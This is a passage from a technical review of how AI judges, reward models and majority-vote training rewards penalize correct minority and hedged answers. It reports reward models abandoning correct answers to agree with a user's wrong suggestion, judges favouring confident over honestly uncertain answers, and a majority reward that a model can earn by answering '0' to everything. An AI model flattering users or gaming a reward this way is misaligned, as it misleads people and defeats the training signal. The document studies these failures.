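These rejections depend heavily on how strict the judge is. With the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, many of them wrong, so the researchers raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35%. That judge's threshold rose to about 0.98, and it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 0.96 probability of being correct. Nothing suggests that it would have scored a wrong city higher. The stricter threshold penalized correct answers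 about which the judge was slightly less certain.

Using several judges gave little protection against rejecting correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Some overlap is inevitable because strict judges reject many answers. If each judge independently rejected half of the correct answers, the figure would be 50%. The higher rate suggests that the judges' errors were correlated, even though the four judges came from different companies.

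No historian disputes that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, so these answers are not minority positions. The study shows that a group of AI judges can all rate a whole category of true answers as doubtful and penalize them for it. No one has tested whether the judges do the same to answers that contradict an expert consensus.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

An AI judge given an answer key should score answers by the key, not by its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct keys with false ones. They asked 13 AI judges to mark each answer only by whether it matched the key. For each question, the judge saw one answer that matched the false key, which it should have accepted, and one that gave the true answer, which it should have rejected. A judge that relied on its own knowledge instead of the key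 would get both wrong.

Many judges did this often. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% with the true keys to 36.2% with false keys taken at random from other questions. GPT-4o's fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drops were smaller when the false keys were plausible, at most 22 points among the seven judges for which the main results give figures. A correct minority position is usually plausible too, so the smaller drops are probably the better guide to how judges would treat one.

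Lee and colleagues also tried wrong keys that matched the judge's own beliefs. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges understood the instructions and had trouble only when the key contradicted their knowledge. The loss was larger when the false key named someone famous.

Newer judges did much better. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points on the science questions with random keys, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 was the model most affected by conflicts between its own knowledge and the information it received, which suggests that the problem could grow in stronger models. But that result apparently comes from answering questions, not grading them, so Lee and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 are more relevant.

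The replacement keys were false, so a judge that overruled them was factually correct, and the experiment doesn't measure a penalty on true minority answers. Overruling a key protects the correct answer when the key repeats an expert error that the judge can recognize, but it preserves an old mistake when experts have corrected the key and the judge still relies on older text. A developer who updates a rubric after a medical reversal should therefore check that the judge applies the new criterion.

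### A preference for familiar text

Human raters may also prefer answers that sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log-likelihood + noise

The log-likelihood measures how predictable the text is to a language model without assistant training. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good answers.

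To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one language model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more predictable by one standard deviation got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. Strong optimization can turn this modest advantage into a large one, as the earlier calculations show.

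Four other preference datasets showed a similar pattern. The preferred answer was more predictable, as measured by various language models, in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, so the more predictable answers may also have been more accurate. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence of a preference for familiar text, but the matching relies on the raters' own judgement of correctness. If a rater marks a correct answer as wrong because it contradicts a mistaken consensus, that answer gets a lower correctness rating than its orthodox rival, and the pair drops out of the matched sample. The study could therefore detect something like an orthodoxy discount, but it would miss most inversions. Predictability also depends on wording. An unusual claim in plain language may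 be more predictable than a familiar claim in awkward language, so writing style could explain part of the effect.

A related experiment separates the effect of familiar names from that of familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. In one case, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

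The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 between the popularity of the chosen option and whether it was correct. Much of this correlation is built into the test, because every wrong option in that version was more popular than the correct one. The change in accuracy is more informative. When famous wrong options replaced random ones, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several smaller open models stayed about the same or improved, perhaps because a very famous name that doesn't fit the question is easy to rule out. The models were choosing answers, not grading them, so the experiment shows only that famous wrong options can lead some models to choose incorrectly.

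### Whether training gives judges a taste for the predictable

If raters prefer predictable text, models trained on their choices might come to prefer it when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this change in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of both had released copies from successive stages of training, so the researchers could compare each trained model with the untrained model it came from.

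Every copy wrote short stories from ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Training clearly changed the writing. Surprisal per token, measured with a model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models' stories and 24% to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr models' stories.

The judges changed far less. When they were asked which story was better, the estimated shift toward the more predictable one was less than one percentage point for every trained judge. The estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but the researchers put an upper limit of about 5 points on the shift, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The untrained OLMo-2 judge already favored predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair, so some of the preference may come from learning to predict text.

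Training did damage the judges in another way. When asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that both untrained judges had passed. One trained judge preferred a story with its words in random order to the original 87% of the time.

The small shift is evidence against the idea that assistant training reliably makes a judge favour familiar answers. It does not contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns human raters. A reward model trained directly on those raters' choices might pick up more of their bias than a prompted judge does. Neither result can establish how graders treat unfamiliar facts. Stories have no correct answer, so the experiment measures only taste.

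### Split votes that look like settled ones

A reward model could at least apply a smaller penalty when experts are divided, since the minority is more likely to be right in those cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether standard reward models do this. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been released with only combined labels. After they set aside pairs with only slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

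Reward models trained on the majority labels were tested on new pairs of answers. On MultiPref, the reward model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.786 of winning when no rater had preferred the losing answer, and 0.798 when the raters had disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.751 and 0.722. The reward models therefore favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. The MultiPref averages come from only 127 agreed pairs and 178 divided ones, so the small difference between them means little.

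Training on every individual vote, which should in theory preserve the size of each split, did not solve the problem. It lowered the reward model's certainty on both kinds of pair, to 0.669 for agreed MultiPref pairs and 0.663 for divided ones. The model apparently could not predict from the text which unseen pairs would divide people. Reward models designed to predict a range of scores were somewhat better at identifying divided pairs, though far from perfect.

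AI judges behaved similarly on MultiPref. A prompted judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it declared a winner less often, in 57.3% of the divided pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones.

Most of these disagreements were about taste. In samples of divided pairs, the researchers found that answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual and other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%, and even then the minority was not necessarily right. In one example, raters split over two answers about how to find a generator in modular arithmetic, and both answers named an algorithm designed for something else. The study shows that a reward model can lose the information that a minority disagreed, but it does not measure whether correct minority answers are penalized.

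### Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees

Fein and colleagues tested whether a suggestion from a single user changes which answer a reward model scores highest. They took questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and kept only those on which the model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so that a switch to a wrong answer could not be explained by the model's inability to identify the correct one. Then they added a suggestion to the user's message and scored the answers again.

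| Reward model | Preferred the wrong answer when the user suggested it | Preferred the correct answer when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Three of the five reward models resisted the wrong suggestion in most cases, and the best did so more than three-quarters of the time. But two models that perform well on standard tests differed greatly. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept the correct answer when the user supported it, yet gave it up more than half the time when the user suggested something else. Good overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will resist a confident user.

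The last column shows that the DeBERTa model abandoned the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its high switching rate in the other columns reflects general instability as well as agreement with the user. Skywork-Llama-8B also abandoned about 11% of its correct answers when the user suggested them, so some of its switches to wrong answers may have come from the changed prompt alone.

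The researchers tried to remove the bias by finding a direction associated with agreement in the reward model's internal activity and subtracting it. Whenever this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also had another drawback, such as less agreement with correct ones. A user's opinion is often useful evidence, so a reward model that ignored it entirely would lose information.

This is a penalty on true answers, but the benchmark's correct answers are mostly standard ones and only one person opposes them, so it measures a preference for answers that agree with that person. A version whose prompt said that most specialists hold the wrong view would be closer to the direct test. Resistance to the wrong view might be lower there, because deferring to specialists is usually more reasonable than deferring to a stranger.

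### New research hypotheses

Unlike benchmark questions, research hypotheses often have no accepted answer yet. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions of the scientists' own recent papers. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

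Three prompted AI judges, including one that could search the literature, agreed only weakly with the scientists, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The researchers also gave leading reward models pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The best model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, agreed with the scientist 55% of the time about which hypothesis was more probable, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also the model most resistant to wrong suggestions in Fein and colleagues' test.

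A grader that is close to guessing adds a lot of noise, but it does not consistently favor expert opinion. Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, and agreement about probability rose to 67% in both biology and social science. This is a clear improvement for a developer who wants to reproduce expert judgement, but it also ties the reward more closely to the experts' errors.

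The scientists preferred ideas similar to their own, which may have introduced error into their ratings. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. They may have been right, since they had presumably chosen their own hypotheses for good reasons. Nobody tested the generated hypotheses, so the study measures agreement with experts and their preference for familiar ideas, but cannot show whether low scores penalized true minority answers.

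Many correct minority positions are negative claims, such as the claim that a common treatment does nothing. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 language models in their study proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists did. This finding concerns the hypotheses that models write rather than how graders score them, but a reward can reinforce only the answers that a model produces.

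Familiarity can also help a grader. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, mixed the hypothesis from each of 1,323 published papers with 15 incorrect alternatives. They gave a language model the background and research question, then ranked the 16 hypotheses by the scores the model gave to the words of each. The published hypothesis came first 33.0% of the time on average across seven models and two ways of scoring. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5 to rank the hypotheses, it put the published one first 16.6% of the time. Random choice would do so about 6% of the time.

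The published hypothesis is the one researchers pursued, but it may not be true. Still, the result fits a broader finding in *When are likely answers right?* that more probable answers were often more accurate, although the relationship varied across models, benchmarks and methods of generating text. A grader that favours familiar answers can therefore score well on an ordinary benchmark, where the familiar answer is usually right, and still fail on the few questions where it is wrong.

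## Training experiments in which the majority answer is the reward

Researchers have to train a model to see how a mistaken reward affects it over hundreds of steps, because scoring prepared answers can't show this. The clearest such experiments use a majority of the model's own answers in place of a panel of experts. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, in 2025 to improve models on problems without known answers. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, so researchers can check afterwards whether the majority was right.

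### One problem, 64 answers

The model answers a problem many times, typically 64. A program counts the final answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half the votes. Each response that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0. Group-relative training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. When the model answers the problem again later in training, the new answers produce a new pseudo-label.

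Suppose 24 of the 64 responses give the correct answer, 30 share one wrong answer, and the other 10 give various wrong answers. The 30 earn the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the normalized score of each rewarded response as √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of responses that earn the reward. Here f is 0.47, so each response with the popular wrong answer gets +1.06, and each of the others, including the 24 correct ones, gets −0.94. With a true answer key, each correct response would have received +1.29 and each of the rest −0.77.

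The mistake is still reversible at this point. If the model's underlying probabilities match these shares, the correct answer would win about 21% of new majority votes by chance. Once training has moved the split to 60% for the wrong answer and 25% for the correct one, the correct answer would win only about one vote in 2,000.

Majority rewards can work surprisingly well even when the majority answer is wrong. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) explains that this is because a model's errors are often spread across many different answers. Suppose that of 64 responses, 9 give the leading wrong answer, 5 give the correct answer, and 50 give less common wrong answers. Those 50 correctly earn zero, so 78% of the rewards are right. When 24 responses are correct and 30 share the leading wrong answer, only 10 of the 64 rewards are right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also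 reports that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. But the correct minority earns zero in both examples, however many of the other rewards are right.

### Why the early favourite usually wins

A majority reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn it without solving the problems. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its answers to each problem would all agree, so it would earn the full reward.

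*PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a majority reward drives the model to whichever answer it initially thought most likely, right or wrong. There must be finitely many answers, each with some initial probability, and a single favourite. The reward must also equal each answer's average chance of winning the vote, which removes the luck of any particular sample. Each round then follows

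new probability ∝ current probability × exp(chance of winning the vote/β)

The model's most likely answer also has the best chance of winning the majority vote, so its lead grows every round until it has all the probability. In the example, the wrong answer has about a 79% chance of winning the vote and the correct answer has about 21%. At β = 1, the first round raises the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one from 1.25 to about 2.25.

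This formula penalizes movement away from the model's latest version. Penalizing movement away from the original model instead would limit the damage. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that exact optimization against a wrong majority lowers the correct answer's probability below its starting value, but that repeating the optimization with a fixed penalty has no further effect. At β = 1, the correct answer's probability in the example would fall from 37.5% to about 21% and stay there.

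Real training uses sampled votes, so the favourite can lose. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the runner-up overtakes it. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not directly affect the others, this is approximately

1 − Φ(g/(σ√η))

g is the initial log-odds gap between the two answers, η is the size of each training step, σ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Smaller steps average over more votes, so the initial favourite is more likely to win. In one illustration with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time.

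In a real network the answers share parameters, so training on one answer also shifts the others, which can favour the runner-up even without luck. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and found that a formula without this effect fitted the results only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached 95% probability, and that answer stayed ahead in all of them. Luck early in training can therefore make a correct runner-up win or a correct favourite lose, and either result tends to last.

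### The Correct-Answer Extinction Window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through this kind of training in three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). For each problem, they took the majority answer from 64 responses and trained the model on 32 of those responses, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

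A problem counted as "learned" if its accuracy rose from below 15% at the first three checkpoints to at least 50% at the last five, and as "degraded" if it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points. Across the three models and two benchmarks, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025, the models could already solve 44.5% of problems reliably. They learned only 0.7%, while 21.6% degraded.

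These percentages are consistent with a pool of 1,590 cases, from three models on 530 problems each. Results differ widely between the models, and nearly four-fifths of the degraded cases come from Llama on MATH-500. The table gives the results for that benchmark, with the average accuracy of single answers before and after training in the last two columns.

| Model | Reliably right throughout | Learned | Degraded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
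|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Overall accuracy rose for all three models, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed any degradation. Qwen3-4B, the strongest model after training, degraded very little because its majority answer was already right on most problems.

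The extinction window is the early period in which the correct answer can still win some votes. Lin and colleagues measured it on problems that ended up degraded or had been wrong all along. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems at first and almost none by the last third of training. Some of this fall comes from how the researchers selected the problems. They chose them partly for ending badly, so the group would show a decline even if other problems had improved. But they also found that degraded problems rarely recovered, which agrees with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues observed.

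Lin and colleagues tracked a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key, which is how often the most popular answer changed from one step to the next. While it changed often, 41.1% of Llama's responses were correct, and after it settled only 3.3% were. The vote settled before accuracy visibly dropped. However, votes also settle when the model has found the right answer, so a settled vote alone is ambiguous.

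The Llama results seem inconsistent. Accuracy on the model's degraded problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points. These problems made up 53.8% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points, but overall accuracy rose by 8. Gains elsewhere could not have made up the difference, because the model learned almost nothing new and was reliably right on few problems. Lin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the 53.8% figure may be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B's losses were smaller and do not raise this problem.

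### Keeping the minority alive, or declining to choose

Lin and colleagues tested a fix that gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the responses used for training. This reward applies only while the leading answer keeps changing, and makes up at most 30% of the training objective. In the 24-against-30 example, the correct answer would qualify. If both parts of the objective use the usual normalization, its score would improve from −0.94 to about −0.27 at the maximum weight. Training would still make the correct answer less likely, but more slowly, which leaves more time for it to win a vote by chance and recover.

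Across four benchmarks, this repair alone raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 27.6% for Llama, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. The full method also reduces rewards when the vote is unstable and often skips problems that were once contested but have since settled. With all three parts, the share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama got worse, including milder declines, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. A popular wrong answer can earn the minority reward as easily as a correct one, and raising the weight of this reward above 30% made the results worse.

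Yan and colleagues instead reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example, it has 46.9% but leads by only 9.4 points, so neither answer gets a positive reward. The method still penalizes rare answers that the model produced with above-average uncertainty.

With 64 samples per problem, this repair raised the average of one small model from 34.6% to 35.3% and that of a mathematics model from 41.4% to 49.3%. Most of the mathematics model's gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, on which ordinary majority training had collapsed. Without Minerva, the gain was about 2 points. The small model did worse on Minerva with the repair, scoring 29.5% compared with 33.5% without it.

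Abstention can't filter out a wrong answer that leads by a wide margin. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by an unlucky sample from errors caused by a model whose most likely answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces the first kind but makes the second more certain, as in the earlier example of judges who are each right only 40% of the time. They conclude that the second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because the votes look the same whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

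### Evidence beyond the vote count

Running code can provide some of that outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each response's reasoning into a short program, runs it and compares the output with the response's final answer. Responses whose answers match the output get extra votes. If 8 of the 24 correct responses matched, none of the 30 wrong ones did, and each match counted as two votes, the correct answer would win by 32 votes to 30.

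The gains were larger on harder problems. For a small mathematics model, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500, where the variation between runs was larger than the gain. The check can also confirm a wrong answer when a response is based on a misreading of the problem, because the program can still carry out the calculation correctly.

Mehrish and Vascon look for evidence in the responses themselves. Their method builds a graph that connects responses with the same final answer, and makes a connection stronger when the wording of the reasoning is similar and the model was confident. The method then finds the group whose members support each other most. Suppose a correct group of n responses competes with a larger wrong group of m. If c is the average strength of the connections within a group, the correct group wins when

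c(correct) > c(wrong) × (m − 1)/(n − 1)

A correct group of 24 can outweigh a wrong group of 30 only if its connections are about 1.26 times as strong. A correct group of 8 against 24 needs connections 3.3 times as strong. Similarity of reasoning alone can't produce the larger ratio, because it changes the strength of a connection by a factor of at most about 1.8 in the settings tested. Confidence must make up the difference. The measured confidence gap lowers the required ratio by about 70%, which makes it possible to recover the correct answer in both cases. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers, the required ratio rises.

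Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the graph method improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the ordinary vote. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50.7% to 56.9%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 37.4% with the graph and 42.0% with the vote. The method can recover the answer of a coherent and confident minority, but that answer is sometimes wrong.

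A small set of known answers makes a more direct fix possible. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a checker on problems with answer keys, giving extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities, then froze it and used it on different problems. If the checker rejects the most popular answer, it examines the second most popular. If it accepts neither, no response earns a reward. In the 24-against-30 example, this method could reward the correct answer outright.

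On 92,160 responses from one training run, the checker cut the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the rewards for incorrect answers but withheld rewards from more correct ones. Final accuracy improved in all nine settings. In the setting used for this run, it rose by less than a point to 70.5%, compared with 70.9% for training on true answers. Training the checker on known answers cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18% on another set of responses.

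Most of these gains are small compared with the differences between research groups. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 with the ordinary majority reward, and its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Liao and colleagues used the same model, data and reward, started from the same accuracy, and reached 61.6%, which is higher than the 57.3% that Lin's group reached with its full repair. Lin's group trained for longer, which may have given wrong answers more time to take over. Comparisons within each study are still useful, but they do not establish which repair is best.

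### A panel of different models

Asking other models is another way to get outside evidence. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that errors on the same problems had a correlation of 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, an unlimited number of samples from one model would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and an unlimited number of models from different families about 2.1.

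Liu then tested agreement as a training signal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that matched a target answer and trained the model to imitate them. The target was the model's own most common answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. Liu later repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, in percentage points.

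| Source of the target answer | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

For the smaller model, the panel produced most of the gain that true answers did and three times the gain that self-agreement did. Liu attributes this to the panel's less correlated errors. But the panel also included two models with 7 billion parameters, so the reason may instead be that it was more accurate than the model in training. Either explanation fits the fact that the panel's advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Liu ran each version only once and used a single round of imitation, so the experiment does not test whether a panel prevents the gradual collapse that repeated voting can cause.

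A panel can't correct an error that all its members share. Four leading models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that two were grading mistakes. In one of the others, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole while the answer key gave it per gram, which is closer to a shared convention than a false belief. When the models do share an error, a reward based on their consensus would count the wrong answer as correct.

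### How far this applies to human experts

The percentages in these studies don't transfer to expert panels. The studies take votes from repeated samples of one model, while doctors have trained in different places and treated different patients, so a wrong majority among them has different causes. A model that trains on its own majority answer also gradually stops producing the minority answer. If 30% of doctors hold the correct view, training a model on the majority's answer doesn't change what those doctors believe.

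A fixed expert label can still do more harm to a correct answer than self-voting does. A model that votes on its own answers will usually keep a correct answer it already favours. If an expert label is wrong, training rewards the mistake from the first step, even if the model initially gives the correct answer 90% of the time. But when the experts are right, their label can correct a wrong answer that self-voting would have reinforced. Expert labels could also create a feedback loop if the experts begin to rely on the model whose answers they judge. Some "expert" rewards already come from models. Three language models draft ConRub-Med's rubrics, which makes them closer to Liu's panel than to a poll of doctors.

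Abstention is probably the easiest repair to adapt, since a developer can decline to reward either side when experts are closely divided. Rewarding coherent reasoning would be riskier. Doctors who learned the same mistaken explanation would give similar reasons with great confidence, and a method like Mehrish and Vascon's could favour their answer even more strongly than a vote would. Most medical claims also can't be checked as quickly as code can be run.

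A checker like the one Shen and colleagues built would need examples in which the expert majority is known to be wrong. A first attempt seems feasible, since they set aside only 130 problems to develop their checker for MATH-500, and systematic reviews have confirmed 209 of the medical reversals described earlier. A harder test would be recognizing a mistaken consensus that no trial has yet overturned.

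## Trials of rewards for calibrated confidence

Even when a model cannot establish that a consensus is mistaken, it can give the consensus answer and attach a probability to the minority view. Training will favour such answers only if the reward does not penalize expressions of doubt, but reward models usually penalize them.

### Reward models that prefer certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of phrasing a response. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe") −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged responses implies that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters whose choices trained the model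 had a much weaker preference, choosing hedged text about 9% less often than plain text. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable because the answers are well-established facts, but this one looks far larger than the raters' choices justify.

Leaving out doubt also affects readers. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the response was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So a model that states the consensus without qualification sounds certain, even without emphatic words.

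In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of each existing answer, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

Newer and better reward models still penalize expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers that lacked the phrase. The addition lowered the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points, with a drop of 9.4 points for DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. This difference does not show that newer models penalize doubt more, because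 DeBERTa's accuracy was already near chance on some of these questions and had less room to fall.

They also compared wrong answers with and without the hedge. A good reward model should prefer the hedged version, but Skywork-Llama-8B did so in only 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the benchmark. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one benchmark but strongly preferred the unhedged version on two of the others.

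The correction that Fein and colleagues had tried against agreement with users worked much better against this bias, cutting the average penalty to less than 2 points for the newer models while accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model favoured and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

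*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that AI judges were biased against hedged answers, while people who graded answers for correctness were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Asking raters whether an answer is correct might therefore produce less bias against hedging than asking which answer they prefer, although these results come from different tasks.

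Some developers deliberately penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a limit on hedging words such as "possibly" based on the description's length. It multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from avoiding penalties for errors by qualifying everything. That is a real risk, but counting words cannot distinguish evasion from well-founded doubt.

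In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of current models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so hedges carried some information about errors, but they missed most of them. These figures describe the finished models and do not show how much of the problem comes from their rewards.

All these tests use general expressions of doubt or a single confidence score. None measures the reward for an answer such as "guidelines recommend waiting, but there is about a 30% chance that this advice is wrong". Such an answer is more informative than "I'm not sure" and might earn a higher reward.

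### The Brier score and a 30% doubt

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

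Suppose a model gives a dissenting view a 30% chance of being true. If it reports 30%, its penalty is 0.49 when the view turns out to be true and 0.09 when it is false, for an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0% has an expected penalty of 0.30, and reporting 50% has one of 0.25. For any true probability p and reported probability q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

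The first part does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore does best by reporting 30%.

A reward for correctness alone has no such effect. If the only alternatives are the consensus and the dissenting view, asserting the consensus has an expected reward of 0.7 and asserting the dissent has 0.3. Stating the doubt adds nothing to the reward, and if the grader marks down hedging even slightly, asserting the consensus without qualification has the highest expected reward. The table compares this reward with one that subtracts the Brier penalty from the score for correctness.

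| Answer and stated confidence in it | Expected reward for correctness alone | Expected reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Consensus, 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Dissent, 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Dissent, 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The combined reward still favours the answer that is more likely to be right, but it also rewards honest reports of doubt. This incentive weakens quickly as the doubt gets smaller. Reporting zero instead of 30% lowers the reward by 0.09 on average, while reporting zero instead of 5% lowers it by only 0.0025. The Brier score therefore does little to preserve minority views judged unlikely, even though the difference between 5% and zero decides whether later evidence can change the conclusion, as the ulcer example showed.

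The methods that Leng and colleagues propose are not proper scoring rules, although they also aim to improve confidence. One of them compares an answer's ordinary reward with a running average of past rewards. It adds a bonus for confidence if the answer scored above average and a penalty if it scored below:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

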